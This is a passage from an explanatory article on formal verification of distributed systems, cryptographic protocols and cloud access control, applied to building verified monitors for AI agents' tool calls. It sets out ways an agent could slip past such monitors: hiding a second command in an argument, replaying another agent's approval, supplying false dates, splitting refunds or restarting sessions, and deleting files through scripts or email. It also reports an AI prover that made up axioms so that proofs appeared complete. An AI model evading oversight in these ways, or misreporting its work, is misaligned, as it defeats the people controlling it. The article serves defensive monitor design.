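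Such "metastable" failures are still among the most important causes of cloud outages, according to *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai's 2025 survey of the methods used there. AWS engineers now study them with simulations, some of which reuse existing TLA+ models. A monitor that compares each step with the design might not detect such a failure, because the design may allow every retry.

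The other limit is the gap between design and code. Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code implements the verified design, and the Amazon report's answer is "we do not know". Nobody at Amazon knew of a tool that could compare code for systems of that size with a high-level specification. The report argues that verifying the design is still useful, because code that correctly implements a faulty design is still faulty, and because engineers who understand a design well write better assertions, which are checks inside the code that some condition holds at that point.

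### Bugs in verified implementations

Proving the running code correct, as Leroy did for CompCert, would close this gap. Researchers have done so for a few distributed systems, and Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched three of them for bugs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service in step on several machines, while Chapar is a simple database that stores values under names. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

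| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 |

The interface is the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk, together with the assumptions about them that the proof relies on. Verdi's server crashed when the network delivered only part of a client's request, because its code could handle only requests that arrived in one piece. It also deleted its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang.

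Another bug in Verdi would be dangerous in a monitor. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check whether a command's arguments contained any, so a client could hide a second command inside an argument of the first. If a monitor for an AI agent reads a tool call as one deletion and the file store reads it as two, the second deletion goes unchecked, even if the monitor's decisions have been proved correct.

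A bug in IronFleet's build tool let every program pass verification when the prover crashed, even one that asserted "false". The tool stopped reading the verifier's report at the line with the number of errors, so it missed a later message about the crash. The prover could easily crash because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once, although the code did ensure this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that protection, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not regard the omission as a bug, because they understood the property they had proved differently. Under either interpretation, a program without the protection could process a user's payment twice and still pass verification.

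Breaking the code on purpose is a useful test for monitors as well. If the proof still succeeds after someone removes the check for an approval, the theorem is too weak. The same test would have exposed many of the theorem statements that had become "True" in the AI-written port of CompCert.

The zero in the table is good evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol mistakes, and they found 12 in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many users, while the verified ones are research prototypes. But the bugs were in the same place as in CompCert, where testing also found nothing wrong with the verified optimisation passes. They found no interface bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems.

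### Checking logs against the design

A company with a large service in operation can rarely rewrite it for the sake of a proof. It can, however, record what the service does and compare the record with the design. This is trace validation, and Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, explain how to do it with TLC. Programmers add a log statement wherever the code completes a step of the design. A log entry can name the action and give the new values of some variables. TLC then looks for a run of the specification that agrees with every entry. If S is the set of runs that the specification allows and T is the set of runs that agree with the log, the log passes if

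S ∩ T ≠ ∅

T can contain many runs because the log may omit some variables, in which case TLC tries all suitable values for them.

In the repaired monitor's design, reading and deciding are one action. If the programmer forgot the lock, a bad run could produce the log "A decides, allowed = 1; B decides, allowed = 2". TLC can match the first entry to a step that lowers "left" from 1 to 0. At the second entry, "left" is 0, so the design requires B to refuse and "allowed" to stay at 1. The log fails because no run of the specification matches it.

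If the log contains only "A decides; B decides", TLC finds a run in which B refuses, so the log passes even though the real monitor allowed both deletions. Cirstea and colleagues warn that sparse logs can hide errors in this way. Sparse logs can also make the search much longer. In one test, a coordinator asked 16 databases whether they were ready to complete a transaction. TLC explored 91 states when the log recorded everything and about 557,000 when it recorded only the names of the actions, even with the more efficient of two search orders.

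A programmer implementing the same protocol might let the coordinator count "ready" messages without noting who sent them. If one database repeats its message after a timeout, the coordinator counts it twice and may complete the transaction before every database is ready. Cirstea and colleagues report that trace validation finds this bug reliably, and did so in less than a minute even with a log of action names.

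Correct code can also fail to match the specification. In another case study, a machine sent itself a message, which the specification forbade for no good reason. Code also often does in one step what the specification does in two. Someone has to look at each mismatch and decide whether to change the code or the specification.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough application. The framework (CCF) is the software behind Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, a tamper-proof record for critical data. Its machines use a modified version of the published Raft algorithm to agree on the order of entries. The code was already in production and had extensive tests when Howard and colleagues started. They combined model checking, random simulation of the specification and trace validation, and found six serious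 bugs in the agreement protocol, five of which could violate safety. They fixed all six before any customer noticed.

One of these bugs began as a seemingly harmless mismatch between the specification and the code. The leader of a group of machines keeps a number for each follower that records how much of the follower's log is known to match its own. When a follower rejected a message, this number stayed the same in the specification but could decrease in the code. Howard and colleagues changed one line of the specification to match the code, then simulated runs of the new version. They found a counterexample of 34 states that violated one of the system's main safety properties. They translated it into a test of about 150 lines, and the real code failed in the same way, which meant that the leader could treat log entries as permanent when they were not.

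In another case, CCF's existing tests had triggered a bug that let a follower discard permanent entries, but the tests passed because their assertions were too weak. The log from the same tests failed validation, which checks every recorded step and doesn't depend on a programmer putting assertions in the right places.

Adding 15 log statements and improving the test software took about a day. The rest took an engineer about two months, mostly to extend TLC and find out whether the code or the specification was wrong. A second, simpler specification for CCF took about a week. CCF's developers now run trace validation automatically as part of their normal testing, which keeps the specification and the code consistent.

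### From design specification to runtime monitor

A program that checks a log against a design is a runtime monitor, with the log as its trace and the design as its specification. It returns "false" if no run of the design matches the log so far. Otherwise it can return only "inconclusive", because the next step may still depart from the design.

Such a monitor is stricter than one that checks a single rule like "no deletion without an approval", because the design restricts every step. It may therefore raise an alarm over something harmless, such as the machine that sent a message to itself. It can also raise an alarm early. For example, the mismatch in CCF's leader was visible in a run where nothing had yet gone wrong.

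CCF does not use the monitor in production. The version customers run omits the log statements. During tests, a single clock orders the events of all machines, but in production each machine has its own clock, so developers would have to add logical timestamps to the messages to order events.

Amazon does check logs from production, using a different language called P. According to the 2014 report, engineers could get useful results from TLA+ within two or three weeks, but Brooker and Desai write that many engineers later struggled with it because it looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS has therefore developed P since 2019. In P, engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is close to how they already think about their services, and a model checker searches the possible runs. Teams working on S3, DynamoDB, Aurora and other services have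 used it. When S3 changed so that a reader always sees the latest version of a file, P exposed several design bugs early in development.

In 2023, the P team built PObserve, which checks whether structured logs from a system running in testing or production match behaviour that the P specification allows. The engineers therefore use the same specification to search the design for bugs before they write the code and to monitor the code afterwards. Brooker and Desai do not report how many faults PObserve has caught, so the best published evidence for the approach still comes from testing, above all from CCF.

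PObserve checks logs after the system has acted, so it cannot enforce the design. Cirstea and colleagues name enforcement as future work. Trace checking may be fast enough for it. Howard and colleagues cut the time to validate one trace from about an hour to less than a second by switching TLC to a search that stops at the first matching run. A delay of just under a second would be too long for most databases but might be acceptable for an AI agent that is about to delete a file. An agent's monitor would also avoid the problem with clocks if all tool calls passed through it one at a time.

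### Specifications written by AI

All of this depends on someone writing the specification. Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to make that easier, but AI models were still poor at it in mid-2026. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave models plain-English descriptions of systems and used TLC to check the resulting specifications. The strongest model's specification was correct in 16% of cases. With the names the checker expected, the figure rose to 26%, so some of the failures were probably due to naming. Open-weight models reached at most 1%. All of the models produced valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so loading without errors is weak evidence that a specification is correct.

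Even these scores may be too high, because the reference specifications come from 13 public code repositories and a model may have seen them in training. *ALIAS* (2026) tests for this with renamed copies of 111 of the tasks. A model that had only memorised the originals should do worse on the copies.

Passing TLC's checks is not sufficient either, since a monitor that refuses everything also satisfies "allowed ≤ 1". People who use a model to write a specification should therefore also use TLC to check that the system can do what it should be able to do, for instance reach a state with allowed = 1.

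Another approach is to generate the specification from existing code. Specula, a program that won a 2025 TLA+ Foundation competition, does this. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) objects that Specula mainly ensures correct syntax and doesn't address whether the specification has the right meaning. A monitor based on such a specification could also miss bugs, because a faithful description of the code allows everything the code does, including its bugs. CCF's specification also began as a description of existing code, according to Cirstea and colleagues. It exposed bugs because the engineers had separately written down what must always be true, for example that the permanent entries on any two machines never contradict each other.

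## Cryptographic protocols: proofs against an active adversary

A cryptographic protocol is a set of rules for exchanging encrypted or signed messages so that the participants can, for instance, agree on a secret key or confirm each other's identity. The networks that Amazon's engineers modelled lose, delay and reorder messages by accident, but the designer of a cryptographic protocol has to assume that an attacker does this deliberately and also invents messages. A proof about the protocol therefore has to cover every move an attacker could make. A monitor needs the same kind of proof if the agent it watches may look for a way round it.

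### The Dolev–Yao adversary

The standard attacker in these proofs, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, controls the network. It can read, intercept, delete, copy and replay any message or send new ones, but it cannot break the cryptography. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends the assumption of perfect encryption by arguing that no protocol could be secure without it and that the attacks of interest bypass encryption.

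Messages in this model are symbolic terms, not strings of bits. Write {m}K for the message m encrypted with key K. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, gives rules for what an attacker can produce from a set of messages:

- any message in the set;
- two messages joined together, or either half of a joined message;
- {m}K, if the attacker can produce both m and K;
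- m, if the attacker can produce {m}K and the key that undoes K.

The attacker can apply these rules in any order and as often as they like. A value N stays secret if the attacker cannot derive it in any possible trace, so secrecy in this sense is a safety property.

Dolev and Yao showed that a program can decide security in their original model in polynomial time, according to *Formalization of security* (2026). But real protocols generate fresh random values in each run, and *AutoTam* (2026) notes that this makes the problem undecidable in general. Tools must therefore limit the number of runs or use heuristics that may not find an answer.

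### Lowe's attack on Needham–Schroeder

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. Two participants, A and B, use it to confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a private key that only the owner can use to decrypt it. They also use nonces, which are random numbers generated for a single run. If both already have each other's public keys, the protocol has three messages:

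1. A → B: {Na, A}K_B
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}K_A
3. A → B: {Nb}K_B

Only B can decrypt the first message, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B sent it. Only A can decrypt the second message, so when Nb comes back, B wrongly concludes that A is at the other end and wants to talk to B.

Lowe modelled A, B and an intruder I, who has all the powers listed above and is also an ordinary user with a key of their own. He gave the model to FDR, a model checker that tests whether every trace of a system is also a trace of its specification. The specification was that B may complete a run with A only after A has started a run with B, which has the same shape as "no deletion without an earlier approval". FDR found this counterexample:

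| Step | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → I: {Na, A}K_I | A starts an ordinary session with I, who learns Na |
| 2 | I → B, posing as A: {Na, A}K_B | B believes that A wants a session |
| 3 | B → A: {Na, Nb}K_A | I intercepts the message but cannot read it |
| 4 | I → A: {Na, Nb}K_A | I passes it on, and A takes it for I's reply to step 1 |
| 5 | A → I: {Nb}K_I | A has decrypted Nb and sends it to I |
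| 6 | I → B, posing as A: {Nb}K_B | B completes a run with A |

The intruder breaks no encryption and simply gets A to do the decrypting. Lowe's repair adds one field to the second message, the name of the sender:

B → A: {Na, Nb, B}K_A

In step 4, A now receives a message that names B where it should name I, and stops.

The protocol had been public for 17 years before anyone broke it, and Lowe mentions that somebody had published an incorrect proof of it. The attack begins when A willingly contacts the intruder, I, so a model that treats the intruder as an outsider would have missed it.

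FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system where A and B each take part in one run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. Checking the deletion monitor with a single file needs the same kind of argument to extend the result to more files.

### Proofs while TLS 1.3 was still a draft

The TLS protocol secures connections on the web. Its working group used to patch it after each published attack. For version 1.3, which the group began drafting in 2014, it invited researchers to analyse the drafts before release. Many used ProVerif or Tamarin, tools that search for attacks in the symbolic model and can also prove that none exists for any number of sessions.

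Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled draft 10 in Tamarin and showed that it met its goals for key exchange. They then added a feature planned for the next draft, which lets a server ask a client to authenticate itself after the handshake, the initial exchange of messages. With this addition, an attacker could impersonate a client in a resumed session. The finding supported proposals to make signatures cover more of the session. Later drafts also added "binders", which tie a key from an earlier session both to the handshake that created it and to the one that reuses it. Like Lowe's extra field, binders stop an attacker from moving a valid message into a different conversation.

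Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi analysed draft 18 with ProVerif. Their model included attackers who force the two sides to use weak algorithms or the previous version of TLS. They also used it to find an attack in which two parties share a key but are mistaken about whom they share it with.

By draft 21, the protocol had changed so much that Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, needed a substantially new model. It covers six of the eight properties that the draft required. It leaves out the protection of the participants' identities and does not properly cover attacks that force a weaker version or algorithm. The attacker is stronger than Dolev and Yao's because they can also steal keys. No protocol survives the theft of every key, so each theorem has to list the thefts it excludes. The main secrecy theorem amounts to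 this: if A establishes a session key with an authenticated peer B at time t, the attacker never learns it, unless the attacker

- stole B's long-term signing key before t;
- stole a temporary key-exchange secret of A or B before t; or
- stole a key that A or B kept for resuming sessions, at any time.

The words "before t" in the first condition mean that someone who records the traffic today and steals B's signing key next year still cannot read the recording.

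The modelling took about three months, most of it spent breaking the proof into lemmas small enough for Tamarin to prove automatically. With the lemmas in place, a complete proof took about a week and could use 100 GB of memory.

Cremers and colleagues also found that a client cannot determine whether the server has accepted its certificate. In their example, a server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and all other data in an insecure log. The server rejects a client's certificate but continues the connection. The client proceeds as if authenticated and sends sensitive data, which the server writes to the log. This violates none of the standard's stated properties. The working group decided not to change the protocol and left the matter to applications.

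Cremers and colleagues published the draft's text beside the corresponding parts of their model, with notes on what they had left out and often why. A monitor's developers could do the same with a company's written policy, so that people who cannot read temporal logic could see which sentences have no formula.

### What the WPA2 proofs left out

In WPA2, the security standard for Wi-Fi, a device and an access point use a four-message handshake to confirm that they share a key and to derive a session key from it. Researchers had proved that the session key stays secret and that the two sides authenticate each other. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still expose some of the traffic.

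When one of the handshake's messages arrived a second time, the device installed the session key again, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. The attacker didn't learn the key, and authentication still worked, so everything the proofs had established remained true. But the models had no step for installing a key, so nobody could use them to state or prove that a device installs each key only once.

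A monitor can fail in the same way. Suppose each approval allows one deletion, and a proof shows that the number of deletions never exceeds the number of approvals. If the model treats an approval as a single event, it leaves out the network that delivers the approval. When the network delivers the message twice, the real monitor may count two approvals where a person gave one. Numbering the approvals and ignoring repeats fixes this, but the proof can show that the fix is needed only if the model includes messages that arrive twice.

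### Verified cryptographic code

A proof about a protocol does not cover the program that runs it. HACL* is a library that implements most modern cryptographic algorithms, with proofs about its code. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote it in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that the code is memory-safe, which excludes errors such as reading outside an array, and functionally correct, which means it computes what a mathematical specification of the algorithm requires. EverCrypt, from the same project, puts HACL*'s C code and verified assembly behind a single interface and chooses a version that suits the processor.

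Firefox and Linux use code from HACL*. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writes that 245,000 lines of verified F* generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The compiler from F* to C adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code, for example where it handles byte order on different processors. The guarantee also depends on F*, the F*-to-C compiler, the C compiler and any system libraries.

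Apple has verified its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. The implementations are part of corecrypto, a library on more than 2.5 billion active devices. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), verification exposed a missing step in an early version of Apple's ML-DSA code that caused wrong output in rare cases. Apple fixed the error before release and thinks ordinary tests would probably have missed it.

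Testing can catch subtle bugs too. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an error in a hash function that appeared only when a caller requested the output in several pieces. If a piece began partway through a 64-bit block, the code wrote the first few bytes of that piece and then overwrote them. The proof work exposed the error. The library's developers found it independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations, as Csmith does with compilers.

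In November 2026, Google DeepMind connected proofs about the Signal messaging protocol with proofs about the code that implements it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes AI agents that generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. The proofs cover the handshake, which sets up a shared secret even if the recipient is offline, and the mechanism that keeps changing the keys during a conversation. They show, among other things, that stealing a device's current keys does not expose earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again afterwards.

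The proofs cover the machine code, so the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base. The trusted base does include about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. These could contain errors, since testing found a missing limit in CompCert's much smaller semantics. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proofs assume the low-level cryptographic components are correct and apply to a version compiled for Linux on 64-bit ARM processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* therefore goes too far in concluding that "Signal is safe".

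The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), and human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers tested the system by putting two old bugs back into the code, and each time it proved the altered version insecure. That is a good sign, although two bugs are a small sample. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Signal's own earlier verification made the job easier.

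### Defects in libraries presented as verified

Libcrux is a library from Cryspen, a company that Bhargavan co-founded. It combines code from HACL* with new Rust code, only part of which Cryspen has verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen defects in libcrux and a related library. Kobeissi, who had worked with Bhargavan on TLS 1.3, runs Symbolic Software, which sells security services.

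Nine of the defects were in unverified code. One, again a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another let a message counter return to zero, so the library would reuse a one-time number. Both fit the pattern from CompCert and the verified distributed systems, where most of the bugs were outside the proof.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. One concerned a step in ML-KEM that expands a d-bit number y by computing 3329·y / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest integer. To round with integer arithmetic, a program adds half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and rounding down. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and belongs in the reverse operation. It gave 832 instead of 0 for d = 1 and y = 0.

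The program itself used the right constant, so nobody could have proved that it satisfied the wrong specification. This contradicts the argument in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) that even a finished proof would only have shown the code to be correct by the wrong definition. The error in the specification survived because the build system "admitted" the relevant file, accepting its statements without checking their proofs. By default it also admitted a file containing the false lemma that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed this second file as fully verified.

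Bhargavan's article, published on 12 February 2026, replied to the first few defects, all in unverified code. He took responsibility for one of them, which was in code that his test machines never ran. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. Symbolic Software answered with the faults in the specification and the lemma. The two sides can both be right about the ML-KEM specification, since the code that users run was correct but the mathematics it was supposed to match was not. They disagree more directly about procedure. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen verifies all the code again before accepting a change, but Symbolic Software reports that no automated check in the repository ever turned on verification of the slow files. Bhargavan later conceded to The Register that "we did not do great" in handling Cryspen's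 security advisories, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

AI provers can leave similar gaps. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that at first reported 97.1% of a library's proofs as complete. An audit found that 11 of them rested on axioms the AI had made up and another 5 broke other parts of the library. The developers had forbidden such proofs only in the prompt, and they now use programs that reject them. A team that verifies a monitor should likewise make the build fail whenever a proof is missing or an axiom is not on an approved list.

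### The monitored agent as the adversary

The designer of a monitor can model the agent as a Dolev–Yao attacker. For the file store, the agent can make any tool call, with any arguments, in any order, and can replay anything it has read, but it cannot forge a person's approval or alter the monitor's memory. These two limits are assumptions, like perfect encryption in the Dolev–Yao model, and engineers have to enforce them by other means, such as signed approvals and a separate process for the monitor. The theorem to prove is that no sequence of calls by such an agent leads to a deletion without an approval. FORGE, a system that checks AI agents' tool calls against policies, also assumes that the agent is untrusted.

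The theorem doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or training, so it still holds if the company switches to a different AI model or the agent reads a document containing hidden malicious instructions. The induction proof for the deletion monitor already has this form, because it doesn't rely on any assumption about how the agent chooses its calls.

Lowe's attack suggests that a signed approval should name the agent it is meant for. Suppose two agents share the file store, and a person signs the message "delete 7" for the first agent. If the message doesn't name that agent, the second can copy it and use it for a deletion approved only for the first. The message should also include a request number to prevent reuse. The TLS theorems list the thefts that could break their guarantees. A designer might similarly prove that no unapproved deletion happens unless somebody has first stolen an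 approver's signing key.

The protocol model of an attacker's possible actions is harder to apply to AI agents. Needham–Schroeder has three kinds of message, and a handful of rules define everything an intruder can make from them. A participant rejects any message that does not have the expected form. An AI agent with shell access, however, can delete a file by running a script, moving another file over it, or scheduling a job for later. A proof can cover every string the agent might send to the shell, but it needs a definition of which strings count as deletions, and no short list of rules provides one.

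Engineers can recover a small vocabulary by replacing the shell with a few narrow tools such as delete(x), though this limits what the agent can do. Some tools are still open-ended. If the agent can send email, it can ask a colleague to delete file 9, and the monitor will classify this as a permitted call to the email tool.

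## Cloud access control: SMT solvers and a verified decision engine

Cloud providers already run monitors with a small, fixed vocabulary. Before a cloud service carries out a program's request to read a file or delete a database, an access-control system allows or denies it. The customer's policy is the monitor's specification, and refusing the request is its fallback. Such a monitor usually checks each request without reference to earlier ones, which makes it simple enough for automatic proof but limits the rules it can enforce.

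Cloud access control can fail in two ways. The policy may allow something its author wanted to prevent, or the engine, the program that evaluates policies, may make a decision that contradicts the policy. A proof about the engine covers every possible policy, whereas a proof about a policy covers one customer's rules, and the customer has to repeat it whenever those rules change.

### Comparing policies with a solver

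Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids certain requests. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a rule has a scope, which restricts who is asking, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. It can also have conditions that begin with "when" or "unless". *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the rules combine: Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, and it denies everything else. If p₁ to pₘ are the conditions of the permit rules and f₁ to fₙ those of the forbid rules, then policy P allows request r exactly when this formula is true:

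P(r) = (p₁(r) ∨ … ∨ pₘ(r)) ∧ ¬(f₁(r) ∨ … ∨ fₙ(r))

To find out whether P allows anything that another policy Q denies, one asks an SMT solver:

Is there a request r with P(r) ∧ ¬Q(r)?

Any solution is a concrete counterexample. If there is no solution in either direction, the two policies are equivalent.

AWS built a tool called Zelkova to answer such questions about policies written in the older language of its Identity and Access Management service (IAM). According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, AWS now uses automated reasoning in IAM Access Analyzer, which determines who can reach a customer's resources, and in S3 Block Public Access, which checks whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. In the bucket check, P would be the bucket's current policy and Q would be a policy that denies every request from outside.

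AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* works through a comparison for an online shop. An AI agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Somebody then narrows the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. Write q for the quantity and L for "the order includes a limited edition":

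- old policy: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L
- new policy: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The new policy is strictly more permissive than the old one, although its extra condition makes it look stricter. It allows any order that satisfies q ≥ 50, L and q ≤ 200, which the old policy denies. AWS's example is an order for 73 units of a limited edition. The opposite case has no solution, because the old policy allows only orders with at least 50 items and no limited edition, and the new policy allows all of those too. AWS's open-source analysis tool reports this automatically, and the shop has to decide whether it wanted the more permissive policy.

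As noted earlier, an SMT solver may give up without an answer. To avoid this, Cedar's designers kept the language small, with no loops and no way to store anything between requests. *How We Built Cedar* describes the translation into formulas as sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no difference between two policies, there is none. Completeness means that every difference it reports is real. Decidability means that an algorithm can always reach an answer, though it may take a long time.

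The same method finds mistakes within a single set of rules. AWS gives three examples, slightly simplified here:

| Rules | Question for the solver | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permit a refund if the customer's tier is Gold and the tier is Platinum | Does this rule allow any request? | No. The author meant "or" |
| Permit a discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the tier is Platinum | Does this rule leave any discount request out? | No |
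| Permit Gold refunds under $100; forbid Gold and Platinum refunds under $500 | Does the permit rule ever have an effect? | No. The forbid rule always overrides it |

In the third case, the solver shows that the rules conflict but cannot determine which of them is wrong. Many mistakes cause no conflict. If someone types 5,000 instead of 500 in a refund limit, the rule still allows some requests and denies others, so it passes all three checks. To catch this error, someone has to write a separate requirement that every refund must be under $500 and ask the solver for a request that violates it.

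### Proof and testing for the engine

All of this assumes the engine evaluates policies as the formula describes. AWS used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to rewrite the policy engine for its own services, and compared the new engine's decisions with the old one's. A proof alone would not have been enough, because customers had written their policies for the old engine and any change in its decisions could have wrongly denied or granted access.

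AWS designed Cedar for verification from the start. *Cedar* (2024) reports that AWS engineers modelled the language in Lean and used Lean's theorem prover to prove important properties of the design. One such property is that forbid overrides permit: for every request r and every set of rules, if some fᵢ(r) is true, the decision is Deny. The order of the rules also makes no difference, because the formula above combines them with ∨, which gives the same result in any order.

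The engine that customers run is a separate program in Rust. Cedar's developers check it against the Lean model with differential testing, in which they give both the same policies and requests and compare the decisions. Csmith does much the same with C compilers, but it needs a majority vote to guess which compiler is wrong. Cedar's developers have proved properties of the Lean model, so a disagreement most likely means a bug in the Rust code.

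Differential testing gives a weaker guarantee than CompCert's, because it covers only the cases that someone generates. The guarantee is still stronger than what Amazon's engineers had with TLA+, where nobody knew how to compare the code with the design. The comparison is practical for Cedar because its engine is a function that takes a policy, a request and some data and returns one of two answers. A monitor for an AI agent could have the same form, and differential testing would then let its developers write the production code in any language.

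Even a correct engine can make decisions that people don't expect. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, according to *How We Built Cedar*. Ignoring a forbid rule can let a request through, whereas ignoring a permit rule can only lead to a denial. AWS reduces this risk by checking policies against a schema, which lists the types of principal, action, resource and data that rules may mention. This check excludes whole classes of errors before anyone uses the policy.

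### Cedar as a monitor for AI agents

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. AWS announced a preview of Policy, a component that checks every tool call against Cedar rules, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The calls pass through a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks all calls by default, and permit rules allow calls to particular tools under particular conditions.

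AWS treats the language model as an untrusted actor, much as designers of cryptographic protocols treat the network. In this view, instructions in a prompt offer no protection, because a hidden instruction in a document can override them. The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny. This avoids futile attempts, but the security comes from the check on each call, which would stop an agent that guessed the name of an omitted tool.

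People can write the rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. AgentCore then generates a schema from the tool descriptions and checks that the rules mention only tools and parameters that exist. Next, it runs the solver to look for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. It sends any errors back to the language model for correction. AWS writes that this loop significantly improves the accuracy of the translation but gives no figures. When someone attaches the rules to a gateway, AgentCore analyses them together and rejects the set if it finds a logical error.

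A rule can depend on facts from different sources. In one of AWS's examples, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the agent cannot alter, while the quantity and product types come from the agent's own tool call. Relying on values the agent supplies is harmless for some facts. If the agent requests a $400 refund and the tool pays exactly that amount, a limit on the requested amount also limits the payment.

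Other facts the engine relies on are only the agent's claims. Another of AWS's rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which the engine gets from the tool call. If the agent enters last week's date for an order from last year, whether by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it, the rule doesn't apply. The shop then pays a refund it wanted to forbid, even though the engine evaluated the policy correctly. To prevent this, the refund tool would have to look up the date itself, or the monitor would need a record of what an earlier lookup returned.

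### Ten refunds of $400

Suppose the shop permits any refund under $500. An agent can then issue ten $400 refunds, or $4,000 in total, without breaking the rule. No ordinary Cedar rule can prevent this. According to AWS, Cedar always makes the same decision on identical requests, so if it allows the first refund, it also allows the tenth. The shop could keep a running total elsewhere and pass it to Cedar with each request, but then the monitor depends on the program that keeps the total.

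*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) names this as a limitation of request-by-request authorization for agents whose work depends on the order of actions. In August 2026, AWS added "temporal policies" to AgentCore. These policies can depend on earlier actions in the same session. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each just below the approval threshold. Temporal policies are written in Dogwood, a language that includes all of Cedar and adds conditions on past events.

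AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* contains a rule that adds up the money an agent has transferred and forbids the next transfer once the total reaches a limit. The sum includes the transfer under consideration. The shop could adapt this rule to forbid any refund that would take the session's total for the past 24 hours above $1,000:

| Refund | Amount | Session total with this refund | Decision |
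|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $400 | $400 | allow |
| 2nd | $400 | $800 | allow |
| 3rd | $400 | $1,200 | deny |
| 3rd, again, in a new session | $400 | $400 | allow |

AgentCore can therefore express the missing rule, but only within a session. The caller supplies the session's identifier with each request, and a new identifier starts an empty history. If the agent's own code chooses the identifier, the agent can start again whenever it reaches the limit. AWS writes that such a limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". The shop would need a separate, trusted program to assign the identifiers, and would also have to decide how many sessions one customer's refunds may involve.

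AgentCore also limits each user's activity across all tools, but it counts requests, tokens and connection time in windows of a second or a minute. That would slow a burst of refunds without capping the total the agent pays out in a day. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition in a history rule can look back at most 24 hours, each rule can have up to three temporal operators, and each engine can hold up to 25 such rules.

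Timing can also be a problem. One of AWS's sample rules is meant to limit an agent to one transfer per approval. It permits a transfer if none has completed since the last approval, so it would also permit a second transfer while the first was still in progress. The same error occurs in the TLA+ example, where two processes each read the number of approvals before either had lowered it. An agent that waits for each result before making the next call would not trigger the error.

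### Rules that differ from their descriptions

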